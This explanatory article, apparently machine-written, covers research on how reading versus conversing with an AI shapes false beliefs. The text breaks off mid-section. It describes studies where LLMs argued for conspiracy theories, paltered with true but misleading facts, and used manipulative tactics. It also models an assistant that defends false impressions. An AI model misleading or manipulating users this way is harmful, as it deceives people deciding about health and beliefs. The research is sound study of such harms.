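# Reading an AI answer or talking with the AI: how the two formats affect the false beliefs researchers measure

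## How researchers measure the beliefs an AI answer leaves behind

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. People ask assistants about medicines, investments, politics and history, and often have no easy way to check the replies. Psychologists, political scientists, computer scientists and AI companies have therefore begun to measure what people believe after an assistant answers them. Some researchers give participants a finished AI text to read, while others let participants talk with the assistant and question what it tells them.

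In a hypothetical case, a man considering buying a herbal supplement asks an AI assistant whether it harms the liver, and the assistant replies, "No study has found liver damage." The reply is true, but only because no researcher has ever studied the supplement's effect on the liver. The man may well conclude that scientists checked and found nothing wrong.

### The steps of an experiment

To measure how that reply affects people's beliefs, researchers start with a belief probe, a question that records what a participant believes about a claim. Participants might rate the claim "Researchers have tested whether this supplement damages the liver" from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Some participants, chosen at random, then read the assistant's reply, which is the exposure, and answer the same probe again. The rest form a control group, who also answer the probe twice but read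 something irrelevant in between, such as an AI text about houseplants.

The wording of the probe matters because it determines whether the ratings can be scored. The researcher knows that the claim about testing is false, so any movement towards 100 is towards a false belief. If participants had instead rated whether the supplement is safe, their ratings might have moved just as far, but nobody could have scored them, because nobody knows whether it is safe.

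*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, talked with an LLM instructed to argue for or against the theory, and then rated their belief again. The first study used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

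Asking people the same question twice lets researchers compare each person's two answers, which removes much of the noise from differences in starting beliefs. Repeating a question could bias the results if people stick to their first answer or guess what the experimenter hopes to see. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (2020) tested for this in six studies and reports much greater precision with little or no bias. Those were survey experiments in political science, so they support the practice for AI conversations only by analogy.

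### Misleading answers and paltering

An answer is misleading if it leaves the reader with a false belief, whether or not any sentence in it is false. The supplement reply would pass a fact-check and still be misleading. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) established misleading people with true statements as a subject in the psychology of deception. It defines paltering as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". In one of its illustrations, a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate tells her that more than 100 people applied and that he interviewed the ten strongest. Both statements are true, but she wrongly infers that she has serious rivals.

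Rogers and colleagues distinguish paltering from the better-known lies of commission and omission. An assistant that replied "Trials have shown that it is safe for the liver" would be lying by commission, because the statement is false. If the man remarked that somebody must have tested the stuff and the assistant did not correct him, it would be lying by omission. A speaker who palters introduces the false idea, whereas a lie of omission works only as long as the other person doesn't ask the right question.

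Rogers and colleagues describe a palterer as a person who intends to mislead. Whether a language model means anything by its sentences is disputed, but an experimenter can leave that question open by using a definition based on the reader's belief, because the probe detects a false belief regardless of what produced the sentence.

Such a definition also partly avoids having to sort statements into honest and misleading ones, which judges find hard. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which human and LLM persuaders tried to steer people towards an answer, sometimes the wrong one. Judges found false statements in 51% of the LLMs' conversations and statements that were technically true but misleading in 37%. They agreed least about the misleading category, with a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and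 1 is perfect agreement. Persuaders used misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations.

Counting suspect passages can also give a poor idea of their effect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. On public policy topics, the model used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in what participants thought or did afterwards on those topics. Another LLM counted the tactics, so the percentages are estimates, but a gap that wide should have shown up in people's answers if the number of tactics were what moved them.

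Costello and colleagues come closest to measuring paltering by its effect. In their third study, they told an ordinary GPT-4o to argue only with accurate and truthful claims. When the model argued for the conspiracy theories, belief in them still rose by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 points without the instruction. The 4.55-point average includes the conversations, about 15% of the total, in which the model would not argue for the theory at all. The researchers attribute the remaining rise to paltering, in which the model picked out suggestive facts and left out their context. False claims may explain some of the rise, because an automated fact-checker still rated 5.9% of the claims as false. But belief also rose by 5.12 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

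### Calculating belief shift

Belief shift is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the control group. With E for the average rating in the exposed group and C for the average in the control group,

$$\text{belief shift} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose that the people who read the supplement reply rate the claim that researchers have tested it at 40 before and 64 after. The control group starts at 41 and ends at 45. The belief shift is then

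$$(64 - 40) - (45 - 41) = 24 - 4 = 20$$

The reply accounts for 20 of the 24 points. The other four also appeared in the control group, who answered the same question twice and read a text about houseplants in between, perhaps because the question itself made them think somebody must have run a test. Without a control group, a researcher would have attributed all 24 points to the assistant.

The result has to be an average, because people misread even clear answers and one hurried reader's mistake does not make an answer misleading. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) examined how readers respond to AI answers written with more or less detail and confidence, and reports that participants mistook which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of cases. But an average also hides how much individuals differ. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, the mean rise was 13.6 points, but 7% of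 the participants who heard the case for their conspiracy theory moved 40 points or more towards it.

What a comparison measures also depends on what the control group did, which varies between studies. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked with an AI agent that pushed them towards a particular belief, and some of them saw on-screen notices exposing its manipulative tactics. Participants without the notices moved 15.30 points towards the agent's goal on a 0 to 100 scale, and those with them moved 3.30. The 12-point difference is a good measure of the notices' effect but not of the agent's, because both groups talked to the agent.

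Costello and colleagues did not include a no-conversation group. They explain that earlier work with the same procedure found essentially no change among people who chatted with the AI about an unrelated subject. If the same holds in their study, the second term of the formula is about zero, and the change from before to after is enough.

Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, had their comparison group turn over information cards that leaned towards one side, so the results show how much further the AI moved people than slanted cards did. They counted how many participants crossed the midpoint of 50 to the side that the AI or the cards favoured, and how many who already leaned that way moved further along, rather than subtracting averages. These counts would include someone who went from 49 to 51 but miss someone whom the AI pushed from 10 to 45.

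### Beliefs and attitudes

A belief here is something a person thinks is true, whether or not it is. An attitude is a judgement for or against something. "Researchers have tested this supplement" expresses a belief, while "The government should ban untested supplements" expresses an attitude, which a person can hold or reject without making a factual mistake.

Experimenters measure agreement with factual and political statements on the same scale and calculate the change in the same way. Many experiments on AI persuasion use political statements. If participants move ten points towards supporting a ban after talking with an AI, the experimenter has learned that the conversation influenced them. To learn whether it misled them, the experimenter must also ask them about the factual claims the AI made.

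Researchers sometimes use the term "belief change" for outcomes that are not strictly beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues use it for changes in a person's stance on a policy, in how a person would divide an imaginary sum between two investment funds, and in a preference between two invented food supplements. Of the studies above, the one by Costello and colleagues comes closest to measuring belief in the strict sense. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories as false and 2% as true, so a higher belief rating nearly always meant a larger error.

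Some probes fall in between. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 people who talked with GPT-4o, used statements such as "AI can provide emotional support" and notes that participants may interpret them differently. It also questions whether a changed rating reflects a lasting change of mind or a passing willingness to go along, a doubt that applies to any rating taken right after a conversation.

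### Reading the reply or asking about it

In a static arm, participants read a fixed AI text and cannot reply to it. A participant who reads "No study has found liver damage" goes straight to the second probe. In an interactive arm, participants exchange messages with the AI, so a participant who reads the same sentence can ask, "Has anyone studied it?" That message and the AI's reply make up one turn. The AI may answer that nobody has, which corrects the false belief. It may instead answer that scientists have run three trials of the supplement. That is true, but the trials measured sleep, so the participant now has two true statements that seem to support the false belief.

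In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) count an experiment as interactive only if what comes next depends on what came before. An experiment that uses a chat window but fixes the later messages in advance does not meet this requirement, because the participant gets the same messages whatever he asks.

The supplement example could support two opposite predictions. Conversation might protect people, because a follow-up question can reveal the fact that the first answer concealed. Or it might deepen the false belief, because the AI can use each further reply to support that belief and answer the doubt the person has just expressed.

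Whether reading an answer and talking with the AI affect beliefs differently matters to anyone who has to judge whether an assistant is safe to release. Developers have long relied on benchmarks, which grade a model's single answers to a fixed set of questions. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case that such tests can misstate what happens in use. It notes that testing persuasion after one message may lead to a different conclusion than testing it after a ten-message dialogue. A benchmark may overstate harm by counting falsehoods that people would notice and reject, or understate it by missing harms that arise only as a person and a model respond to each other. The argument draws on a review of 21 earlier studies and a framework for designing new ones; the paper reports no new experiment.

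Ibrahim and colleagues call an evaluation static if it grades the model's output without testing any person. The static arm of an experiment, however, does have human subjects, who read an AI message. Ibrahim and colleagues call this "exposure" and count it as a form of human interaction with a model. The static arm therefore measures what a person believes, which a benchmark fails to do, but it leaves out the person's reply.

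Medical research suggests that a model's single answers can be a poor guide to how people fare when they use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study, compared LLMs' scores on medical exam questions with the results members of the public got using the same models on matching scenarios. The exam scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with the results from real users. Simulated users, played by an LLM, also scored better than real people, and their scores correlated only weakly with those of real people. The study measured performance on medical scenarios, so it does not show how far a misleading answer would shift a belief, or in which direction a follow-up question would push it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) adds that some troubling model behaviours appear only after several turns.

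Others have since taken up the proposal. Akbulut and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Ibrahim, required at least five turns of conversation. Their paper describes the methods behind the manipulation results in Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro. They reason that manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their mind, which researchers cannot detect by testing the model alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar argument about deliberate misuse and proposes measuring what a person and a model can do together.

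Xuan and colleagues, writing in May 2026, consider the importance of interactive testing settled but its design wide open. They still defend tests of single responses, which are easy to repeat and to compare across models, and would add interaction only where it is part of what is being measured. Whether it is part of what is being measured for misleading answers is disputed. If follow-up questions seldom change what people end up believing, a test in which people only read the answer will give nearly the right result at a fraction of the cost. If they often do, that test will give the wrong result. Predictions differ on whether the questions would correct false beliefs, in which case the test makes the assistant look too dangerous, or strengthen them, in which case it makes the assistant look too safe.

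## What changes when a reader can reply

Suppose an experiment finds that people who talked with an AI about the supplement ended up more misled than people who read a single reply. The people who talked asked questions, but they also read more claims, spent longer on the subject, typed out their own thoughts and perhaps came to like the AI. Any of these differences could have changed their beliefs, so two experiments that compare reading with conversation may be varying different things.

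### The parts of a conversation

A participant who can reply can choose what to discuss. The man considering the supplement might ask who has tested it, and could learn that nobody has. He might equally ask only about the price and the dose, and then he won't learn this however long he talks.

A contingent reply is an AI message that responds to what the participant has just written. If he types, "Did they look and find nothing, or did nobody look?", a contingent reply addresses that distinction. Tailoring means fitting the content to a person's stated reasons, views or traits. If he has mentioned that he distrusts drug companies, the AI might stress that a small family firm makes the supplement. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. If everyone who asks how many people took part in the sleep trials gets the same answer, that answer is contingent but not tailored. An AI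 with his questionnaire answers could write him a tailored leaflet that he cannot reply to.

Claim dose is the number of checkable claims a participant sees. Suppose a man asks an AI about a supplement and the first reply contains one such claim. After six turns, he might also have read about three sleep trials, a century of use in folk medicine, a purity certificate and a list of countries where shops sell the supplement. These claims could all be true and still make the supplement sound better studied than it is. Researchers who study AI persuasion have varied claim dose separately from how closely replies are tailored to the participant, because either could explain why a conversation persuades.

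The arms also differ in time spent, since the man needs a few seconds to read one sentence and perhaps ten minutes to discuss it. The amount of repetition tends to differ too. An AI may restate in every reply that no study has found liver damage, and people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. Conversation can also add social cues that make the exchange feel like dealing with a person, such as a greeting, the word "I" or text that appears as though somebody were typing it. Finally, the man writes as well as reads. To ask a question, he has to put his doubt into words, which may sharpen it. But if he types, "So it's been tested, good," he may instead talk himself into the false belief.

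### Five formats between reading and conversation

Experimenters need not jump straight from a fixed text to a free conversation. Three formats lie between them, and each adds something different.

| Format | What the man can do | What the format adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Read the reply | Nothing; this is the static arm at its plainest |
| Fixed text laid out as a chat | Read the same reply in a chat window, below a question somebody else typed | Social cues |
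| Menu of questions with prepared answers | Pick "Who has tested it?" or "What is the right dose?" and read the answer | Choice of what to discuss |
| Scripted chatbot | Type whatever he likes, after which the next prepared message appears | His own writing, though he loses the choice |
| Free conversation | Ask anything and get an answer to it | Contingent replies, tailoring, and a claim dose that differs from person to person |

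A scripted chatbot looks more like a conversation than a menu does, but only the menu lets people follow their curiosity in choosing what to read next. Psychologists have used such menus to present arguments about genetically modified food. By the definition of Xuan and colleagues, the menu is interactive and the scripted chatbot isn't. Time spent and repetition can increase with any step from fixed text toward conversation, and an experimenter can also build both into a long fixed text.

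Most comparisons of reading with talking compare the top row of the table with the bottom row, which changes everything at once. Some experiments have changed fewer things at a time, although several of them date from long before language models.

### The same words in a chat window

The smallest step toward conversation changes only how the words are presented. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,222 people in Britain in two experiments, run in June and October 2023. Participants received short answers to general questions, such as how many people died on the *Titanic*. One group read each answer as an encyclopedia entry. Another watched a screen recording in which the March 2023 version of ChatGPT appeared to type the same words. A third heard Amazon's voice assistant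 Alexa speak them. The researchers prepared the answers themselves and put two to four errors into half of them, such as advising people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it won't notice them.

Participants then rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. The gap between their ratings of accurate and faulty answers measured how well they spotted errors. In the first experiment, this gap was not significantly smaller for the chat recording than for the encyclopedia entry (p = 0.212, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the format had no effect). In the second, which had more participants and fewer topics, it was significantly smaller for the chat recording (p = 0.029). The gap was smaller for Alexa than for the encyclopedia entry in both experiments. Removing the brand names for some participants in the second experiment made no difference.

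Anderl and colleagues suspect that social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, is part of the reason. In their first experiment, participants rated social presence at 3.72 out of 7 for the chat recording and 2.49 for the encyclopedia, and those who felt more of it also found the answers more credible. The researchers point out that this is a correlation, because they did not vary social presence separately. They also cite an earlier experiment by Huschens and colleagues, who found no difference in credibility between Wikipedia, ChatGPT and a plain text interface. Anderl and colleagues think ChatGPT's conversational character was less noticeable in that experiment.

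A later study found a clearer effect. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people screenshots of four health claims in Polish, two true and two false. One false claim promoted drinking urine as a therapy, and the other was that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated the claims from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible). The false claims averaged 2.17 in an online article, 2.56 in a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 in a forum post, while the true claims scored between 3.09 and 3.20 in all three formats.

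The forum format raised ratings of the false claims more than the ChatGPT format did, so people's trust in AI can't be the whole explanation. The formats also differed in more than layout, since the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum post came from a username that hinted at medical expertise. The researchers excluded 49 people who could not say which format they had seen, so the result describes people who noticed the format. Even in the forum, the average rating for the false claims stayed just below the neutral midpoint of 3.

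A conversational format can also make people more alert to a missing fact. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024), participants judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant, sometimes without being given its inspection grade. When the grade was missing, those who heard about the restaurant in a conversation were more likely to mention the omission than those who saw a Yelp-style listing, and they reacted to it more negatively. A pause in the recorded conversation made them even more likely to mention it. This result may not apply to the supplement reply, although that reply also misleads by leaving something out. Diners know that restaurants have inspection grades, but "No study has found liver damage" doesn't look as if it omits anything.

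### Taking part and listening in

In all of these experiments, participants watched someone else ask the question. Schober and Clark (1989) ran the classic test of what taking part adds. One participant, the director, described twelve abstract figures to another, the matcher, who had to put them in the right order. The figures were tangrams, silhouettes made of simple geometric shapes, and had no agreed names. The pair repeated the task several times with the same figures. Overhearers listened to the conversation on tape and tried to arrange the figures too. They heard the same words as the matchers but could not interrupt.

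The matchers did better than the overhearers. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) count this among the results that confirmed the theory behind the experiment, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) set out in *Referring as a collaborative process*. In their account, a speaker offers a description, the listener accepts it or asks for a repair, and the two expand or replace the phrase until both are satisfied. For instance, a director might call one figure a skater, and the matcher might ask whether that is the one with a leg in the air. Once the matcher has the right figure in mind, the pair moves on, even if an overhearer is still lost.

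Likewise, somebody who reads the transcript of the man's conversation about the supplement gets answers to the man's questions but not to their own. The overhearers got no replies that addressed their own confusion. They also lacked other things, such as the need to speak and a partner waiting for them, so the experiment measured the combined effect of several components of conversation.

People who watch someone else being tutored sometimes learn as much as the student being tutored. In *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue*, Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian had pairs of college students watch videos of a tutor teaching another student. These pairs learned more than pairs who watched a lecture, and could learn as well as the students in the videos. But they could discuss the video with each other, so they had a conversation of their own. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*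 (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reviews experiments closer to the tape recordings, in which Craig and colleagues filmed each tutored student and showed the film to another student. The tutored students learned more than the viewers in two of the experiments, and the two groups learned equally well in two others.

### Tutoring compared with a text on the same points

VanLehn and colleagues ran seven experiments of their own comparing dialogue with reading, and they took unusual care to keep the content the same in both. Students wrote answers to physics questions, such as whether a light car or a heavy truck experiences the greater force when they collide head-on. The forces are equal, which many people find hard to believe. Some students then discussed their answers with a human tutor or one of two computer tutors, Why2-Atlas and Why2-AutoTutor. Others read short lessons on every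 mistake students were likely to make and then revised their answers. Everyone finished by reading a model answer.

The researchers wrote the lessons by turning the dialogues of Why2-Atlas into prose. Where the program asked which way gravity pulls on a pumpkin and expected the answer "downward", the lesson stated that it pulls downward. The programs, which predate large language models, looked for expected phrases or similar wording in what students typed and chose their next question or hint from prepared material.

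In the first experiment, 86 students who had taken or were taking college physics raised their average score on a multiple-choice test from 64.5% to 77.2%. Adjusted for starting scores, the four groups' final averages ranged from 75.9% to 79.1%. The readers scored highest, but the groups did not differ reliably, even though the readers had worked for about an hour, the students with human tutors for two, and those with the programs for nearly three. A third experiment, with fewer problems and a further test a week later, again found no reliable difference, though most of its measures slightly favoured the tutor.

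Dialogue did help when the researchers gave the same material to students who had never taken college physics. In this fourth experiment, adjusted scores were 74% after spoken tutoring, 66% after typed tutoring and 57% after reading. The advantage over reading was 1.64 standard deviations for spoken tutoring and 0.80 for typed. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and 0.80 is usually considered large. The groups were small, with 14 to 20 students in each. The fifth experiment used somewhat simpler material, and only the students with the lowest starting scores learned more from a human tutor than from the text. In the last two experiments, the researchers rewrote everything for beginners, and the advantage disappeared except on one fill-in-the-blanks test, where students using Why2-Atlas did better.

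VanLehn and colleagues conclude that dialogue teaches better than a text with the same content when the material is too hard for the learner to follow alone but manageable with help. This may also explain why the overhearers struggled. The matcher and director spoke for each other's benefit, whereas a lesson written for students at a given level explains what those students need. The supplement reply would be too hard in this sense for a reader who doesn't know that "no study has found" can mean "nobody has looked". A pharmacologist would see the problem at once and have less to gain from asking.

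In the second experiment, Why2-AutoTutor beat a textbook by about one standard deviation, and students who read the textbook learned no more than students who got no teaching. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a page from a research centre for the science of learning, treats this result as evidence that some activity beats pure reading, while further interaction adds little. But the textbook was less coherent than the lessons and covered its subject more broadly. In the sixth experiment, students who only read the well-matched lessons, without writing any answers, did as well as everyone else. The quality and fit of the text therefore probably explain much of the textbook's failure. An experimenter who compares a free conversation with an AI to a poorly matched article could find a similar advantage and wrongly credit it to the chance to reply.

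Even for the beginners, the researchers could not say which part of the dialogue had helped, but they suggest three possibilities. Human tutors may have explained things that the text took for granted, in which case the content was not the same. Students who have to answer questions may pay closer attention than those who can skim. Or students may learn more by attempting each step and having a tutor correct them than by reading the step. In the supplement conversation, these correspond roughly to a higher claim dose, more time and attention, and the man's own writing together with contingent replies. Time alone could account for some of the gain from typed tutoring, since those students worked for about 209 minutes and the readers for about 85.

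These results may not carry over to AI assistants, for two reasons. First, people mostly type to AI assistants, and typed tutoring helped less than spoken tutoring. In *Communicative Effectiveness of Written versus Spoken Feedback*, Fox Tree and Clark (2013) compared video chat with instant messaging and argue that people work towards a shared understanding differently depending on the medium. Second, slow replies may also have made typed tutoring less effective. Students in that group spent more than half their time waiting for the tutor to type, and an AI assistant largely removes that wait.

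The other difference is who asks the questions. The tutors had a list of likely mistakes and kept probing for them. Why2-AutoTutor also invited students to ask their own questions, but they rarely did. A person using an AI assistant usually has to ask the questions, so the man with the supplement must think of the right one without a tutor who knows what he has misunderstood.

The tutors and directors were also trying to get something true across. In physics lessons, understanding the tutor amounts to believing the truth. Clark and Brennan (1991) write in *Grounding in communication* that people in conversation aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood. Two people can reach that shared belief even when what the listener has understood is false. If the AI answers the man's follow-up question by citing the three trials, he gets a clear, true reply but ends up further from the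 truth than before.

If the pattern from the physics experiments holds here, people who can't judge an AI's first answer on their own have the most to gain from an honest AI's explanations, and they may also be the easiest for a misleading AI to convince. Nobody in these experiments could reply to a speaker who was misleading them, so the experiments don't show whether the chance to reply would help these people judge what the AI tells them or only help them understand it.

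## The argument that follow-up questions expose misleading answers

The case for conversation depends on people asking follow-up questions. The man with the supplement, for example, could ask whether anyone has studied its effect on the liver and get an honest answer. If many people would do the same, a static arm overstates how misleading an assistant is in use.

The argument has four premises, and each concerns only the people for whom the one before it held:

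1. The reader senses that the answer is wrong or leaves something out.
2. The reader asks the question that would bring the problem to light.
3. The reply reveals the fact that the reader was missing.
4. The reader gives up the false belief.

The repair rate is the share of misled readers who get through all four steps. Suppose that 40% of misled readers sense a gap, half of those ask the right question, half of the askers get a reply that contains the missing fact, and 80% of those change their minds. The numbers are imaginary, but they show how the steps combine:

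$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.08$$

Out of 100 misled readers, 40 sense a gap, 20 ask, 10 learn the fact and 8 end up believing the truth. The other 92 remain misled, even though at least 40% of people pass each step. Multiplying the percentages is valid even if suspicious people are also better at asking questions, because each percentage describes only the people who reached that step. The early steps also limit the final result, so if only 20 people ask, even a perfectly candid assistant talking to perfectly reasonable readers can correct at most 20 of the 100 false beliefs.

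The repair rate counts only gains. A conversation can also push some people deeper into error, and a full account has to subtract them.

### Whether readers notice

Readers often miss plain errors. For *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), Łajewska, Balog and colleagues paid 96 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate ten answers each in September and October 2023. The researchers drafted the answers with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and edited them by hand so that some contained errors. One answer advised a hiker who likes Malbec wine to visit Penedès in Catalonia, which does not produce Malbec. Some answers linked to a source, but in the faulty answers the source did not support the claims.

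Łajewska and colleagues conclude that the raters could not recognise the errors. Their table gives p = 0.014 for the effect of the errors on ratings of factual correctness, below their threshold of 0.05, but it lists no effect size, so the difference was probably tiny. A missing or useless source did not significantly lower people's confidence in an answer either. The researchers chose isolated errors that they considered easy to spot, and they expect real ones to be harder to detect.

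A second experiment, with 27 raters, is more encouraging for the argument. The answers contained no planted errors, but some were one-sided. One version of an answer about Richard Nixon's legacy described only how the Watergate scandal damaged his reputation, while another also covered its partial recovery. Raters did mark the one-sided answers as less diverse and less balanced, with small to medium effects. A one-sided answer misleads by leaving something out, as the supplement reply does, so this result bears more closely on the man's case than the wine example does.

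However, the raters answered questionnaire items about diversity and balance, and people reading for their own purposes get no such prompt. Most people also know that a president's legacy has more than one side, so the raters, like the diners who expected an inspection grade, had some idea of what a complete answer would contain.

A supporter of the argument can reply that readers don't need to locate the problem, because a vague doubt is enough to prompt a question. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked people about such doubts. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones that were almost correct. For example, the wrong answer to which country has the most forest per person was French Guiana, which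 has more than any country but is a French territory.

After answering each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of choosing the correct option. When the chatbot was right, the same increase was associated with about one-fifth the odds of doing so. Participants who doubted the chatbot were therefore more likely to reject its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. Because they gave the ratings after choosing an answer, some of their doubt may have come from what they found while checking.

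Participants who said they were familiar with the topic did worse after wrong answers, while those who knew more AI vocabulary, such as "hallucination" (a false statement that a model makes up), did better. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave some participants a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with praise for the question and used emojis. These participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who had the neutral version.

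### Whether they ask

Participants in the same experiment could message the chatbot, press a button that opened a web search, or consult anything else they liked. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Asking the chatbot was the less popular choice. On each question, 76% to 79% of participants sent it no message, and about 60% sent none on any of the six questions.

The argument also needs people to ask more often when an answer is misleading. In this study, whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no significant difference to whether participants wrote to it (p = 0.408). Participants who trusted chatbots more were more likely to write to this one and much less likely to open other websites. This is awkward for the argument because the people who questioned the chatbot were disproportionately those inclined to believe it.

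The low rate of asking may partly reflect the design. Participants who doubted an answer could easily use a search engine, and many did. On a given question, only 27% to 31% consulted nothing. In an interactive arm without a search engine, some of those who searched would presumably have asked the chatbot instead. But most people who saw the introduction dropped out, probably because they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to make an effort.

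After wrong AI answers, participants who sent more messages were right somewhat more often, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.112). If participants replied to wrong answers as often as they did to answers overall, only about 130 of the 597 wrong answers received any message, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Across right and wrong answers together, participants did better on the questions where they sent more messages than their own average (p = 0.037). This is the experiment's best evidence that asking helps, because it compares people with themselves. But participants chose when to ask, so to measure the effect of asking, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same first answer and let only some of them reply.

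How often people follow up varies widely across records of ordinary use. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) covers 67 episodes in which people asked an AI what to buy. In 49 of them (73.1%), the person sent no further message about the purchase. In the other 18, people sent 47 follow-up messages, asking for more options, comparing candidates, or asking about prices and cancellation terms. People who asked these practical questions largely took the first answer for granted.

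*MonitrLLM* (2026) reports at least one follow-up in 61.5% of conversations, a much higher figure. The figure was 69.2% for planning and advice, the category closest to the supplement question, though these conversations averaged only 2.81 turns. The two samples cover different tasks, and the purchase study counted only messages about the same purchase. A second message is weak evidence that somebody is examining the first answer. In five of the 23 conversations in the purchase study with more than one user message, the later messages were about something else.

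*MonitrLLM* also offers some support for the argument. Participants said that the AI had failed them in 30.0% of the conversations with a follow-up and 12.0% of those without, which may be because people go back to the assistant when they can see that its answer is bad. But participants judged the failures themselves, so the figures leave out answers that misled them without arousing suspicion. A man wrongly convinced that scientists have tested his supplement would report a success. Longer conversations also give an assistant more chances to fail, which could explain some of the difference.

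Researchers who sort follow-up messages by purpose get very different results:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *ThoughtTrace* (2026) | Messages that retry or revise the earlier request, out of all user messages | 2.9% |
| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) | Retries that include feedback, out of all user messages in conversations with several turns | 26.5% |
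| *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) | Follow-ups that include feedback, out of all messages after the first in such conversations | 30.5% |

In *ThoughtTrace*, 57.0% of messages extend or deepen the earlier request. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap between its 2.9% and the other two figures, since a message such as "make it more formal" might count as feedback under one scheme and as an extension under another. The lower two rows also cover only people who kept talking, so they don't show how many left after one answer. The argument depends on questions about whether the answer was true or complete, and none of the three categories isolates those.

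People who suspect nothing can still discover the missing fact by accident. The man might ask what dose the researchers used when they checked for liver damage, because he wants to know how much to take, and an honest assistant would have to say that there was no such study. In the imaginary example, 60 of the 100 misled readers noticed nothing. Suppose that 30% of them ask a practical question anyway, that one in ten of the replies reveals the missing fact, and that 80% of the readers who get those replies revise their belief. That adds 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0144, which raises the total repair rate from 8% to a little over 9%. Accidental discovery would matter more when almost any practical question exposes the missing fact than when only a specialist would think to ask about it.

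### Whether the reply reveals the problem

How an assistant answers a follow-up depends on why its first answer was misleading. An honest but mistaken assistant gives a wrong answer without any instruction or tendency to mislead. An assistant that is silent about an omission answers each question truthfully but leaves out facts that nobody asks for. An assistant set on defending the false impression has been instructed or trained to answer each question with more material that supports it. For these three kinds of assistant, the table changes only the chance that a reply reveals the fact and keeps the imaginary figures for the other steps.

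| Assistant | Chance that the reply reveals the fact | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but mistaken | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Silent about an omission | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144 |
| Set on defending the false impression | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.008 |

The argument looks strongest for the assistant that omits something without saying so, since it answers truthfully if asked the right question. But its answers also give readers the fewest signs that something is missing. If only 20% of readers sensed a gap instead of 40%, the repair rate would fall from 14.4% to 7.2%, below the rate for the honest but mistaken assistant.

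An assistant that gives a wrong answer may repeat it when asked a follow-up question. Yazan and colleagues chose six questions on which online sources conflict, and found that chatbots gave wrong answers to at least one of them more often than right ones. Participants who asked the same chatbot again were relying on a source with the same weakness. Those who tended to open other AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, were more accurate over the six questions. Consulting another tool may help more than asking a follow-up question, or the people who do so may be more careful. Their advantage was not significant for the wrong answers alone.

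A reply can also be accurate and relevant but still hide the problem. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happens when people can ask an AI system to explain its advice. Its 306 participants judged whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, first alone and then again after seeing a prediction from an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

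Some participants saw only the prediction. Others could explore explanations on a dashboard, such as which facts about the applicant had most affected the prediction. A third group typed questions in their own words to an assistant that ran on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, and drew on the same explanations. Two more groups used chat windows where they mostly picked questions from buttons.

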